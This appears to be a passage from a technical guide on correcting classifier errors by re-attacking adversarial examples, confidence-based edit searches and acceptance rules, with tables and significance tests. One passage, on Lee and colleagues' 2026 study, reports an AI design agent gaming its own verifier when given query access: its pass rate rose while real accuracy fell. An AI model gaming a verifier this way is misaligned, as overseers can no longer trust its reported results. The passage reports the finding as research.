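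An experiment with random noise supports this explanation for some attacks. Morimoto and colleagues adapted a text defence that classifies 25 altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. They replaced its synonym swaps with random pixel noise. Near a flat boundary, noise should return only about half of the copies to the original region. But with the best noise level tried, the vote recovered 98.8% of the labels after the iterative attack on ImageNet. Those adversarial examples seem to lie in small pockets largely surrounded by the original label's region. After LocalSearch on CIFAR-10, the vote recovered at most 17% of the labels.

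The re-attack also did better than earlier repair methods on CIFAR-10:

| Repair method | Recovery after a single-step attack | Recovery after the Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 9.3% | 40.4% |
| Denoising network | 45.5% | 73.1% |
| Altering areas that an explanation tool marks as important | 58.1% | 93.6% |
| Re-attack with a single gradient | 99.0% | 100% |

The first three rows come from an earlier study with different test images and model weights, so small differences mean little. The comparison also favours a method that always changes the label, because every test image started with a wrong one. JPEG compression can leave a correct label unchanged, but this test doesn't measure that.

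### When the attacker chooses the label

Recovery is harder after a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. Morimoto and colleagues imposed the labels that the classifier had ranked second to fifth on the original image. These are the recovery rates for the single-gradient re-attack on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average size of attack, second to fifth |
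|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 95.7% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 12.2% | 1.06 to 9.18 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels | 99.3% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 76.7% | 0.70 to 1.06 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 93.9% | 90.6% | 86.3% | 0.43 to 0.66 |

The single-step attack moves in a straight line and can pass through other labels' regions on its way to the chosen label. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a minimal change, so it tends to stop just inside the chosen label's region, near the original label's region. The re-attack can therefore recover most of the original labels, even when the attacker imposed the fifth-ranked label. An attacker who knew about the repair could move further.

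One way the re-attack can fail is that another class's region lies between the regions of the imposed label and the original label. Suppose an attacked cat photograph has probabilities of 0.51 for fox, 0.42 for dog and 0.07 for cat. As confidence in fox falls, dog will probably overtake it, and the search will stop at dog instead of cat.

In the other case, the imposed and original regions touch, but following the gradient leads to a different region. If the probabilities are 0.45 for fox, 0.35 for cat and 0.20 for dog, cat is the runner-up. The fastest way to lower confidence in fox might be to weaken the pointed ears, which also support cat. The fox and cat logits then both fall, and dog can overtake them. Taking the runner-up would have worked better here than following the gradient.

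Morimoto and colleagues illustrate each failure with a CIFAR-10 example on a two-dimensional map of the model's features. Such maps distort distances, so they can't show which regions really touch or how common each failure is.

Ordinary attacks often leave the original label easy to recover. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined adversarial examples made with one model's gradients that also fooled another model. It found that 71% of them received one of the top five labels predicted for the original image. This helps explain why recovery is so high when the attacker accepts any wrong label.

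### Adding a detector

The recovery rates don't measure how often the method changes a correct label to a wrong one, because every test image already had a wrong label. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method to an unattacked image creates a new adversarial example. They therefore also tested it with the detector from *Attack as Defense* (2021), which attacks each input and flags those whose labels change unusually easily.

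On CIFAR-10, one version of the detector passed 85.7% of unattacked images. With the DeepFool re-attack, the full system correctly labelled 90.4% of attacked images, averaged over four attacks. Its accuracy on unattacked images was also 85.7%, because every false alarm led to a wrong label. Another version, which used an attack based only on the predicted labels, passed 96.4% of unattacked images, but with it the full system correctly labelled only 74.5% of attacked images.

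If every attacked image starts with a wrong label, the first version raises overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs, and the second only when they make up more than about 5%. The second version recovers fewer labels but gives higher overall accuracy until attacks reach about 40% of inputs. With the re-attack, a false alarm produces a wrong answer, whereas a system that only rejected flagged images would give no answer.

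The formula for gates in an earlier section shows how demanding this is. If the procedure changes every flagged label, it damages every flagged right answer, so u = 1. The share of flagged predictions that are wrong must then exceed

1/(1 + r)

where r is the share of flagged errors that the procedure corrects. Even with perfect recovery, more than half of the flagged predictions must be wrong. Gogulapati's entropy gate flagged about 534 errors and 984 right answers among 10,000 images. Changing all of those labels would lower accuracy by at least 4.5 percentage points, even if every error became a correction.

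### Natural errors are also easy to change

A natural error, meaning one that no attacker caused, has no earlier, correctly labelled version to return to, but it may still lie near a decision boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate how far images lay from the nearest boundary. They found that misclassified images were significantly closer on average than correctly classified ones, and suggest that training pushes the boundary towards mistakes in order to correct them. Their measurements show that natural errors change label easily, but not how often the new label is right.

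Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, studied the two-label case, where switching a wrong label always corrects it. Each of their 40 networks judged whether a face had one attribute, such as wavy hair. The researchers altered the image to lower the score for the network's current answer until the answer changed, without using the true label. Imperceptible changes could correct nearly 73% of the wrong answers on training images.

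Among 40,000 decisions on 1,000 training photographs, the same method corrected 2,753 wrong answers but also reversed 13,268 right ones. Wrong answers were easier to change, but right answers were so much more common that only 17% of the answers it could change were wrong. Accepting every change would have lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) shows that small changes can also correct natural errors when there are more than two labels. A platform's classifier handles some classes badly, so users with images in those classes train a copy of it on its responses, then compute one small pixel change for each affected class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FairFace (a set of face photographs), these changes closed most of the accuracy gap. But the user must already know the true class, as in Papusha and colleagues' repair,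 so the experiment doesn't show that lowering confidence in the current label would find such a change.

### An attack can reveal the right label

Adversarial errors can also contain information about the correct label that natural errors lack. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) repairs attacked images for CLIP. It rotates and flips each image and measures how CLIP's internal features move. If the movements point in similar directions, it uses the average movement to correct the features, and otherwise it leaves the image alone.

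Across 13 datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 62.6% on unattacked images and 80.9% on images that had been attacked and then repaired this way. Some images that CLIP had originally misclassified therefore got the right label after the attack and repair. This is probably because the attacker used the true label to compute the attack, so the altered pixels contained a clue to it. An unattacked photograph that is blurry or shows an unusual breed of dog contains no such clue. Su and Balogh attribute some of their success to a flaw in attacks of this kind.

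Even with its gate, the method lowered accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 85.1% to 79.4%. Su and Balogh also criticise an earlier defence for moving an image's features as far as possible from their attacked position, because this may not move them towards the right meaning. Lowering confidence in the current label has the same weakness.

### How often the runner-up is right

For natural errors, the success of a small change depends heavily on where the true label ranks. *Trade-offs in Top-k Classification Accuracies on Losses for Deep Learning* (Sawada, Kaneko and Sagi, 2020) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with the standard loss ranked the true label first for 75.9% of images and in the top five for 93.1%. The true label therefore ranked second to fifth for about 71% of the errors and sixth or lower for the other 29%. If it is at least as likely to rank second as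 to rank in any one of the next three places, the runner-up is correct for between 18% and 71% of errors.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that models' second predictions on ImageNet were significantly less accurate than their first. That comparison covers all images, so it doesn't show how accurate the second prediction is when the first is wrong. It also allows an image to have several acceptable labels. If a photograph shows a desk with a computer on it, changing "desk" to "computer" may neither correct the label nor make it worse.

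*Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) provides direct evidence on natural errors. The system it describes uses recordings of brain activity to identify which of 1,464 audio segments a person is hearing. Adding scores based on the preceding recordings raises accuracy from 44.4% to 58.8%. Unlike a gradient step, this gives the system new evidence.

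When the right segment initially ranked second or third, the added scores corrected 42% of the errors with the smallest final margins and 84% of those with the largest. When it ranked between 21st and 50th, the figures were 1.4% and 0.6%. A large final margin was a good sign only when the right segment had started near the top. A segment that starts far down the ranking must make up a large deficit to win, which limits its final lead. A large margin can also separate two wrong segments that both still rank above the right one. A user who doesn't know the right segment can't tell whether it started near the top.

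If the probabilities of all the labels are calibrated, the chance that the runner-up is right, given that the top label is wrong, is

p_2/(1 − p_1)

where p_1 and p_2 are the two highest probabilities. For the original cat-or-dog photograph, this gives 0.20/0.30, or 67%. Dog is the best replacement if cat is wrong, but cat is still the most probable label overall. Switching to dog pays only if separate evidence raises the probability that cat is wrong above 60%, assuming that evidence doesn't favour dog or fox.

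Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee that the second-ranked probabilities are calibrated, so the user should count how often the second-ranked label is correct on misclassified examples with known labels. Running the re-attack on the same examples then shows whether following the gradient finds more correct labels than taking the second-ranked one.

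## Setting the acceptance rule and limiting the search

The re-attack follows a direction computed from the gradient. Without gradients, the user has to try many modifications and pick one, and each extra attempt raises the chance of a large confidence drop by luck.

### How luck grows with the search budget

Suppose that irrelevant edits, which have no bearing on whether the label is right, change confidence by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10. Suppose also that their effects are independent. A threshold of 0.20 is two standard deviations from the mean, so a single irrelevant edit passes it with probability

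p = 1 − Φ(0.20/0.10) = 0.023

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. All n edits fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one irrelevant edit passes is 21% for 10 edits and 90% for 100. The largest drop from 100 irrelevant edits averages about 0.25, so a search that keeps the largest drop will usually find a large one even if none of the edits is related to the error. Stopping at the first edit that passes saves time but doesn't change these percentages.

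To hold the overall chance at α, the user can solve the formula for the chance allowed to each edit, which is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), or roughly α/n. The threshold is then

0.10 × Φ⁻¹((1 − α)^(1/n))

The last column below shows how the stricter threshold lowers the chance of accepting a useful edit. It assumes the search includes one such edit, whose drop averages 0.30 with the same standard deviation of 0.10.

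| Edits tried | Chance that an irrelevant edit passes 0.20 | Threshold that holds this chance at 2.3% | Chance that the useful edit passes the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.20 | 84% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.28 | 57% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.35 | 31% |

A larger search budget therefore helps only if it adds useful edits. For example, adding ninety synonyms for unimportant words makes the one good substitution harder to accept.

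Real edits are rarely independent. Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees has nearly the same effect as rotating it by 12. If 100 edits all had the same effect, the chance of at least one false pass would stay at 2.3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is about 13% for 10 edits and 38% for 100. For edits correlated like this, the thresholds in the table are stricter than necessary. Allowing each edit a false-pass chance of α/n is safe whatever the correlation, because the chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

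The normal distribution is also only an approximation. A prediction with confidence 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01 but fall by as much as 0.99, so its changes can't be symmetric. The spread of these changes also depends on the type of edit. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the labels given by frozen convolutional networks, while a 10% increase in brightness changed 2.8%, even though compression altered the pixels less. If both edits shared one threshold, most accepted copies would probably be compressed ones.

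Labelled examples remove the need for these assumptions. The user runs the whole search on flagged inputs whose original labels are right and records the largest drop for each input. The threshold is the value that only 2.3% of these largest drops exceed, so it already accounts for correlation and skew. Dividing each drop by the usual spread for its type of edit makes drops from compression and brightness edits comparable. The threshold is valid only for that search, so the user has to measure it again after adding edits or making them stronger. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) similarly computes calibration error for language models on the selected answers alone.

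### Why more candidates can't rescue a weak test

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the search runs into a ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied systems that generate many answers and use an imperfect test, such as a vote or a judging model, to choose one. Let c be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates that the test accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of success with n independent candidates is

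(c·t/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n], where s = c·t + (1 − c)·f

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows. The first is the precision of the test, and no amount of searching changes it.

If a classifier mislabels a photograph but labels 10% of its modified copies correctly, and the test accepts 80% of those copies and 10% of the others, a search that stops at the first accepted copy has at most a 47% chance of ending with the right label, however many copies it tries. With ten copies, the chance is 40%. Halving the rate of false acceptances would raise the maximum to 64%.

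Repair has an additional problem, because some of the original labels are right and every extra copy is another chance to damage them. Suppose the same test accepts a wrong new label for 1% of the copies of a correctly labelled photograph. Suppose also that 35% of the flagged predictions are wrong, as with Gogulapati's entropy gate. The results for flagged photographs are then:

| Copies tried | Errors corrected | Right labels damaged | Change in accuracy |
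|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.5% | 4.9% | +6.8 points |
| 10 | 39.8% | 9.6% | +7.7 points |
| 20 | 45.9% | 18.2% | +4.2 points |
| 50 | 47.1% | 39.5% | −9.2 points |

The gain peaks at about nine copies and disappears at about 29. These numbers depend on the assumed rates, but in general corrections level off while damage keeps growing. The user can find the best budget by making the same table from labelled inputs.

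For some inputs, the search will fail no matter how many edits it is allowed. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Persistent classification errors probably behave the same way, so if ten varied edits have not changed a label, ninety more of the same kind are unlikely to help.

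### Searching for a typical-looking image

A search can also use a score other than confidence. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, tried to undo rotations, changes of scale and shears (slanting distortions) before classifying an image. Canonicalization means bringing an input into a standard form, such as turning an upside-down photograph upright. Given a score S that is low for inputs resembling the training data, the method searches for

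x′ = the transformed version of x with the lowest S

and classifies x′. The classifier itself doesn't change.

Lindner and colleagues compared about twenty scores. Some use only the classifier's outputs, including confidence, entropy and logit energy, which is −log Σ exp(z_k). Energy is low when any label's logit is large, so searching for low energy closely resembles the top-confidence rule. Other scores measure how far the image's internal features are from those of training images. For photographs, Lindner and colleagues used one of these, the average distance to the nearest training images with the predicted label.

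The photographs came from SI-Score, a benchmark that pastes rotated objects onto new backgrounds. The search tried 17 evenly spaced rotations of each photograph and kept the one with the best score. These are the results for the image classifier ResNet-50:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classify the photograph as it is | 48.0% |
| Search for the lowest logit energy | 48.3% |
| Average the predictions over 16 rotations | 54.9% |
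| Search for the smallest feature distance | 60.7% |

The search with logit energy gained almost nothing, even though it had almost the same rotations to choose from as the search with feature distance. This is probably because an object at the wrong angle can still produce large logits for the wrong label. The search with feature distance did better when the features kept a coarse 3×3 record of position (60.7%) than when they were averaged over the whole image (57.8%).

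Distance-based scores also did best on handwritten characters, sketches and 3D shapes, though a different one was best on each dataset. Lindner and colleagues found that the settings that made a score good at detecting transformed images were not always best for undoing the transformation. It is therefore better to tune the score on the accuracy of the whole search.

#### A better score can bring lower accuracy

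The study compared nine search methods, each limited to 60 evaluations per input. A run of the classifier counts as one evaluation, or two if it also computes a gradient. The table covers three of the methods. Random search spreads its samples over all the allowed transformations. Local refinement then improves the best samples by following the gradient. Coordinate search adjusts rotation, shear and scale in turn. The version shown uses evenly spaced samples, with extra samples for the first adjustment. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the distance from the best score found by any method, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The figures are averages over three scores.

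| Search | Handwritten characters | 3D shapes | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.0%, 0.46 | 40.3%, 0.53 | 21.1%, 0.47 |
| Random with local refinement | 88.0%, 0.27 | 41.9%, 0.44 | not tested |
| Coordinate | 83.0%, 0.22 | 40.2%, 0.48 | 28.7%, 0.69 |

On handwritten characters, coordinate search came closest to the best score but was four points less accurate than plain random search. On sketches, it was furthest from the best score but had the highest accuracy. Local refinement improved both score and accuracy wherever Lindner and colleagues tested it, so searching harder doesn't always reduce accuracy. But a better score doesn't guarantee a better label, because a transformation can make an image look typical of the wrong class.

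The range of the search matters as well as the number of attempts. Lindner and colleagues note that too wide a range wastes samples and lets in misleading low scores. On handwritten digits, limiting shear and scale to a narrower range than the actual distortions worked better than allowing the exact inverse of every distortion. Kalita and Singh also got better results with mild changes. When they made their six modifications stronger, the AUROC of the consistency score for detecting errors fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

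#### The selection gate and the acceptance gate

When the canonicalization method searched on every input, its accuracy on untransformed images fell well below that of the classifier alone, because the search kept "correcting" images that were already upright. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the method reached 64.4% on untransformed images and 56.1% on transformed ones. A network retrained on transformed examples reached 83.2% and 82.1%, so retraining is probably the better choice for users who can do it.

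Lindner and colleagues reduce the damage with two gates:

- The selection gate starts a search only if S(x) exceeds a threshold τ, meaning that the input looks unusual.
- The acceptance gate uses the new version only if S(x′) is lower than S(x).

With both gates, the method kept most of the accuracy on untransformed images and much of the gain on transformed ones. It lost some of that gain because the selection gate skips some inputs that need correcting. No dataset had a realistic mixture of transformed and untransformed images, so the study tested each kind separately, which leaves the best τ for everyday use uncertain.

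The acceptance gate is weak when many transformations are tried. If none of 60 transformations made any systematic difference, the original would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 61 versions. It would have the lowest score only once in 61 times, and the gate would accept a new version the other 98% of the time. Requiring a minimum improvement makes the gate stricter. Lindner and colleagues rescaled the score to its range on a validation set and accepted only improvements of at least 0.1. This gave a better balance on sketches but lowered peak accuracy on transformed ones, and they found that more complex datasets needed such a margin.

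### What searches by language models add

Language models often search for an answer by making several attempts and using confidence to choose among them. This confidence usually comes from the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) they write, so it is a looser measure than the softmax probability of one label.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search for documents and then answer a question from them. An agent gives high probability to words it copies from a document, whether or not the document supports the right answer. In the agent the paper analyses most closely, copied tokens had a log-probability 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, which makes them about 1.6 times as probable. The median attempt copied 93% of its content tokens. On questions where all eight attempts were wrong, average confidence was still 87% of its peak.

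Kook and colleagues replaced confidence with a check outside the model, the share of the answer's words that also appear in the best-matching retrieved document. On 830 questions, weighting the eight attempts by this overlap was 71.1% accurate, compared with 65.7% for weighting by confidence and 62.0% for a simple majority. Most of the improvement came from questions with only one or two right attempts. Weighting by overlap gave a wrong answer on 26 of the 616 questions that had at least one right attempt, mostly because the agent had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion.

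Copying doesn't fully explain the failure of confidence. When Kook and colleagues left the copied tokens out of the calculation, the scores for one question spread out again but were no better at separating right attempts from wrong ones. The finding is another reason to distrust repairs that add material, because the confidence of a language model used as a classifier may come from words that the rewriter supplied.

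Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Confident but Wrong*, that confidence did little to identify useful changes. They trained language models to correct machine translations and compared the results with corrections by professional translators. On literary texts translated from English into Sinhala, a small model gave an average probability of 0.81 to the words it changed correctly and 0.80 to the words it changed unnecessarily. It made more than four times as many unnecessary changes as correct ones.

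They then penalized the model for departing from the original translation. One version applied a fixed penalty to every departure, while another relaxed the penalty when the model was confident. The figures below are translation edit rates, which measure how much editing the output still needs to match the human version, so lower is better.

| Method | Sinhala, literature | Sinhala, poor translations | Marathi |
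|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the translation alone | 24.98 | 59.19 | 22.93 |
| Edit freely | 25.85 | 56.89 | 22.24 |
| Relax the penalty when confident | 25.72 | 56.99 | 22.06 |
| Fixed penalty | 24.98 | 55.21 | 21.73 |

The fixed penalty did best or tied for best in each column, though on literature it only matched leaving the translation alone. Raising the temperature to 2 didn't make the confidence-based penalty competitive. Part of the problem is the task, since about half of a sample of the literary corrections were purely stylistic, and some of the "unnecessary" changes may therefore have been acceptable alternatives. A classification usually has a clearer right answer. Still, the result supports requiring the same minimum evidence for every label change, even when the model is confident.

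But heavy searching doesn't always exploit a weak test. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and gives reasons for its choices. An automatic verifier checks each reason by reversing the choice, for instance by removing a feature the agent called important, and measuring how much performance falls. Because the verifier averages over the stated reasons, an agent could raise its score by stating only the safest ones.

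Lee and colleagues increased the verifier's influence on the search from less than a tenth of the normal variation in accuracy to as much as 64 times that variation. The number of stated reasons did not fall significantly on any of the six tasks. When told to give fewer reasons, the agent gave 18% to 35% fewer on four tasks, so it was capable of that strategy. They call the lack of exploitation largely structural, because the agent's feedback never mentioned the number of reasons and each search made at most 38 proposals.

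The result was different when the agent could query the verifier before submitting its design. On a credit-scoring task, the share of reasons that passed rose from 0.40 to 0.50, while a measure of their accuracy on unseen data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of this fall may come from how the verifier scores designs with few features, and the experiment used only one language model. But a search guided by confidence drops is closer to this setting than to the first, since it runs its own test after every edit.

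### Comparing acceptance rules

The rules below range from accepting any large drop to declining to answer.

| Rule | What it accepts | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop alone | Any edit with a large enough drop | Edits that hardly affect the original label | Accepts flattened distributions and wrong new labels |
| Drop and margin | A drop that leaves one new label clearly ahead | Flattening and near-ties | Misses corrections that end in a narrow lead |
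| Agreement | A new label that several different edits produce | One lucky or faulty edit | More runs of the classifier, and no protection from shared faults |
| Outside check | A new label that a second model or a distance score supports | Errors peculiar to the classifier | Another model or stored training features |
| Abstention | Neither label unless the evidence is strong enough | Forced guesses | Human time or unanswered inputs |

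#### Requiring one clear new label

The drop rule accepts all three of the earlier edits to the cat photograph. Suppose the user also requires the new label to lead every other label by at least 0.20 in logits. Edit A passes because dog leads cat by 0.22. Edit B fails because it ended in a near-tie, with fox leading cat by only 0.12, and edit C fails because it only flattened the distribution and left cat ahead. Checking the margin takes almost no extra computation, but it would accept edit A even if the edited photograph still showed a cat.

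The threshold for the margin, like the one for the drop, should come from running the whole search on correctly labelled inputs.

It is less clear how confident the new prediction should be. *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2025) found that averaging over deformed images worked best after discarding copies with confidence below a moderate threshold of 0.6 to 0.7. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that methods that adjust the model to each image did best when they kept only the most confident 10% of the altered copies, and that selecting by entropy worked better than selecting by top probability. Both results suggest that discarding very uncertain copies helps. However, neither study was trying to replace a suspect label, so labelled examples are needed to decide how strict the rule should be for repair.

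#### Requiring several edits to agree

Suppose five edits act independently, and each has a 5% chance of changing a right label to one particular wrong label. At least one does so 23% of the time, but three or more do so only 0.1% of the time. If each edit has a 60% chance of correcting a wrong label, at least three of the five succeed 68% of the time. Requiring a majority therefore loses some corrections but prevents nearly all changes from right labels to wrong ones.

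If the five edits always succeed or fail together, the risk of damage stays at 5% even when all five agree. Five synonyms for the same word will nearly always succeed or fail together. A synonym, a spelling correction and a change of sentence order are more likely to fail for different reasons. The user also has to choose the five edits before seeing their results, because picking five that agree out of 100 brings back the selection effect.

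*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) shows how much accuracy can fall when altered copies of an image share a fault. The study averaged predictions over 50 randomly altered copies of small medical images, using four models and three datasets. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and for a ResNet-18 on tissue images it fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. Majority voting did no better than averaging, because the rotations and crops disturbed all the copies in similar ways. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, so even a slight rotation changed many of the pixels, and larger images would probably suffer less. Adding the original image to the average helped when there were few copies, but its influence shrank once there were ten or more.

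Counting votes to measure agreement also discards information. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), which covers models for microscope images of tissue, found that majority voting lost about 30% of the gain from averaging probabilities. Kalita and Singh found a similar difference in error detection across 13 models, where the share of flipped and shifted copies that agreed had an AUROC of 0.742, against 0.865 for the copies' average confidence. The histology study also found that averaging over flips and rotations lowers confidence by itself, so a fall in the averaged confidence isn't evidence of an error. A reasonable compromise is to average the probabilities over a fixed set of edits and apply the margin rule to the result.

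#### Consulting a second model or a distance score

A second classifier helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, across mathematics problems. When eight language models judged answers to another set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of them. Adding judges may therefore repeat a mistake and make it look better supported.

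Iyengar also proves that, given many candidates, a majority vote among judges makes acceptance less precise when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Suppose moving from one judge to three raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 84% for right answers and from 20% to 23% for wrong ones. The first rate grows by 5% and the second by 15%, so a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Real judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

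A second model for the expected problem is more promising, although it has to be trained. On EMNIST, Lindner and colleagues sent unusual-looking images to a classifier trained on transformed characters and the rest to the ordinary classifier. This worked better than searching for the best transformation with a learned score, and they conclude that a second model is generally more effective than canonicalization.

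A distance score needs no second classifier, but it needs access to internal features and stored training examples. On the photographs, it added less than 5% to the computing time of a search with logit energy. For the small digit classifier, the stored features increased memory use from about 19 to 230 megabytes.

The outside check should be applied only to the final candidate. If the search uses the check after every edit, it will find edits that happen to pass, and passing will be weaker evidence that the candidate is acceptable. Lee and colleagues' results with direct access suggest this. If the score has to guide the search, as in canonicalization, acceptance should depend on a different check.

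#### Declining to choose

The fitted probability of correction described earlier estimates how likely the new label is to be right. Call this probability q, and let o be the probability that the original label is right, estimated from the same examples. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a human review costs r, and the reviewer is always right, then answering automatically has an expected cost of 1 − max(o, q). Review is cheaper when

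max(o, q) < 1 − r

Suppose the original label has a 40% chance of being right and the new one 45%. Switching improves the odds slightly, but the answer will still be wrong 55% of the time. If avoiding one error is worth five reviews, the user should ask for a review whenever neither label reaches 80%. If no reviewer is available, switching is better here than keeping the original, assuming all errors are equally serious.

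Abstention sends the hardest inputs to review without making the classifier more accurate, so the user should count reviews as well as corrections.

#### Combining the rules

The cheapest checks can come first, so that only a few inputs reach the expensive ones:

1. Apply the gate, and leave unflagged inputs alone.
2. Run a fixed list of perhaps five to ten varied, mild edits, written down before any testing.
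3. Average the probabilities over the original and the edited copies, and look for one new label whose lead exceeds the threshold measured for this list.
4. Submit that label once to a second model or a distance score that played no part in the search.
5. Accept it if its estimated chance of being right exceeds both the original label's chance and the standard for avoiding review. Otherwise keep the original if it meets that standard, and refer the input to a person if neither label does.

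A step is worth keeping only if it improves results on labelled examples. If the second model rejects hardly any damaging changes, for instance, it only adds delay. An attacker who knows the rule can design inputs to pass it, so where attacks are likely, the rule should also be tested against such inputs.

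## Testing the whole procedure

Rules that work well separately can lower accuracy when combined, so the user has to test the whole procedure as it will run. Testing it on ordinary labelled inputs shows whether it corrects more wrong predictions than it introduces. If someone might attack the classifier, the test also has to include inputs designed to defeat the procedure.

### The before-and-after table

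A user who adjusts a setting after seeing the test results fits it to those results, so the order of the test matters:

1. Freeze the procedure by writing down the temperature, gate, list of edits, search budget and acceptance rule.
2. Take labelled inputs that played no part in training or tuning. Their error rate should be close to the one expected in use, because the break-even point depends on it.
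3. Run the classifier alone and then the whole procedure on the same inputs, including those that the gate will leave alone.
4. Cross-tabulate the right and wrong labels before and after.
5. Report corrections, damage, moves from one wrong label to another, and cost.

Here is an example with 1,000 inputs and 100 initial errors, using the earlier rates of 56% for corrections and 5% for damage:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
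|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong at first | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Total | 911 | 89 | 1,000 |

Suppose 18 of the 44 remaining errors changed to a different wrong label and 26 kept the same one. The 18 changes don't affect accuracy, but they matter if some mistakes are worse than others.

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 91.1%, a net gain of 11 inputs. Only the discordant pairs, the inputs that were right once and wrong once, contribute to this gain. With c corrections, d cases of damage and n inputs, the standard error of the net gain is

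√[c + d − (c − d)²/n] = √[56 + 45 − 11²/1,000] ≈ 10 inputs

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of 11, from −0.9 to +3.1 percentage points. McNemar's test makes the same comparison by treating each discordant pair as a coin toss. If the procedure had no net effect, 101 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 56 to 45 about 32% of the time. These results therefore can't show that the procedure helps. At the same rates, you would need about 3,200 inputs for the interval to exclude zero.

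A more cautious procedure might correct 15 labels and damage 4. Its net gain is also 11, but the standard error is only 4.3 inputs and the interval runs from about +0.2 to +2.0 points. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give an interval of about ±2.6 points for both procedures and hide the difference between them.

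Test results should include the number of classifier runs per flagged input as well as the average over all inputs. If the gate flags 15% of inputs and the search tries ten edits on each flagged input, the average is 2.5 runs, but a flagged input takes 11. The results should also include the time spent on rewriting, running second models and human review.

### Three controls

To find out which part of the procedure produced a net gain, the user can replace one part at a time with something simpler.

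The first control uses random edits of the same size. For images, these are random noise with the same limit on pixel changes, and for text, the same number of randomly chosen word replacements. If random edits correct as many labels as the guided edits do, the confidence drop isn't helping to find useful edits.

The second control keeps the search and its budget but accepts candidates at random, at the same overall rate as the real rule. Suppose the search proposes a new label for 300 of the 1,000 inputs. Of these, 70 would be corrections, 205 would be damage and 25 would swap one error for another. The procedure in the table accepted 119 changes. Accepting 119 at random would give about 28 corrections and 81 cases of damage, a net loss of 53. The acceptance rule clearly helps here, even though the procedure as a whole has no proven benefit.

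The third control averages the probabilities over the original and all the edited copies, with no search or acceptance rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, include a control of this kind. Like Su and Balogh's method, theirs repairs attacked images for CLIP by following the average movement of the features when an image is altered. It keeps the 16 of 31 altered copies with the most certain predictions. When their movements agree, it shifts the original features 2.5 times as far as the average, and otherwise it uses the average itself. These are the accuracies over 15 datasets and three attack settings:

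| Method | Unattacked images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| Averaging | 61.5% | 34.8% |
| Larger shift on every image | 58.9% | 92.1% |
| Larger shift with the gate | 61.2% | 91.7% |

Averaging worked best on unattacked images, though only by a little. The larger shift worked far better on attacked images, but the attackers in this test didn't know about the defence.

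### Flips that average accuracy hides

Early results from an unfinished study show why the cross-tabulation matters. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes a library of small text edits and previews how they affect language models. The models answered 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, and the edits changed only the question text, not the answer choices. One edit, which swaps easily confused words such as "of" and "off", had a net effect near zero on every model, yet it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

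In one case, editing a question to read "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" changed a model's answer from the correct "wind" to "snow". A second language model judged that the edit kept the question's meaning.

On average, this edit lowered accuracy by 0.85 points, or about ten questions. Tran doesn't report how many of the fifty changed answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If all of them did one or the other, a net loss of ten would mean that about 20 became right and 30 became wrong. Some may instead have changed from one wrong answer to another, which would make both numbers smaller.

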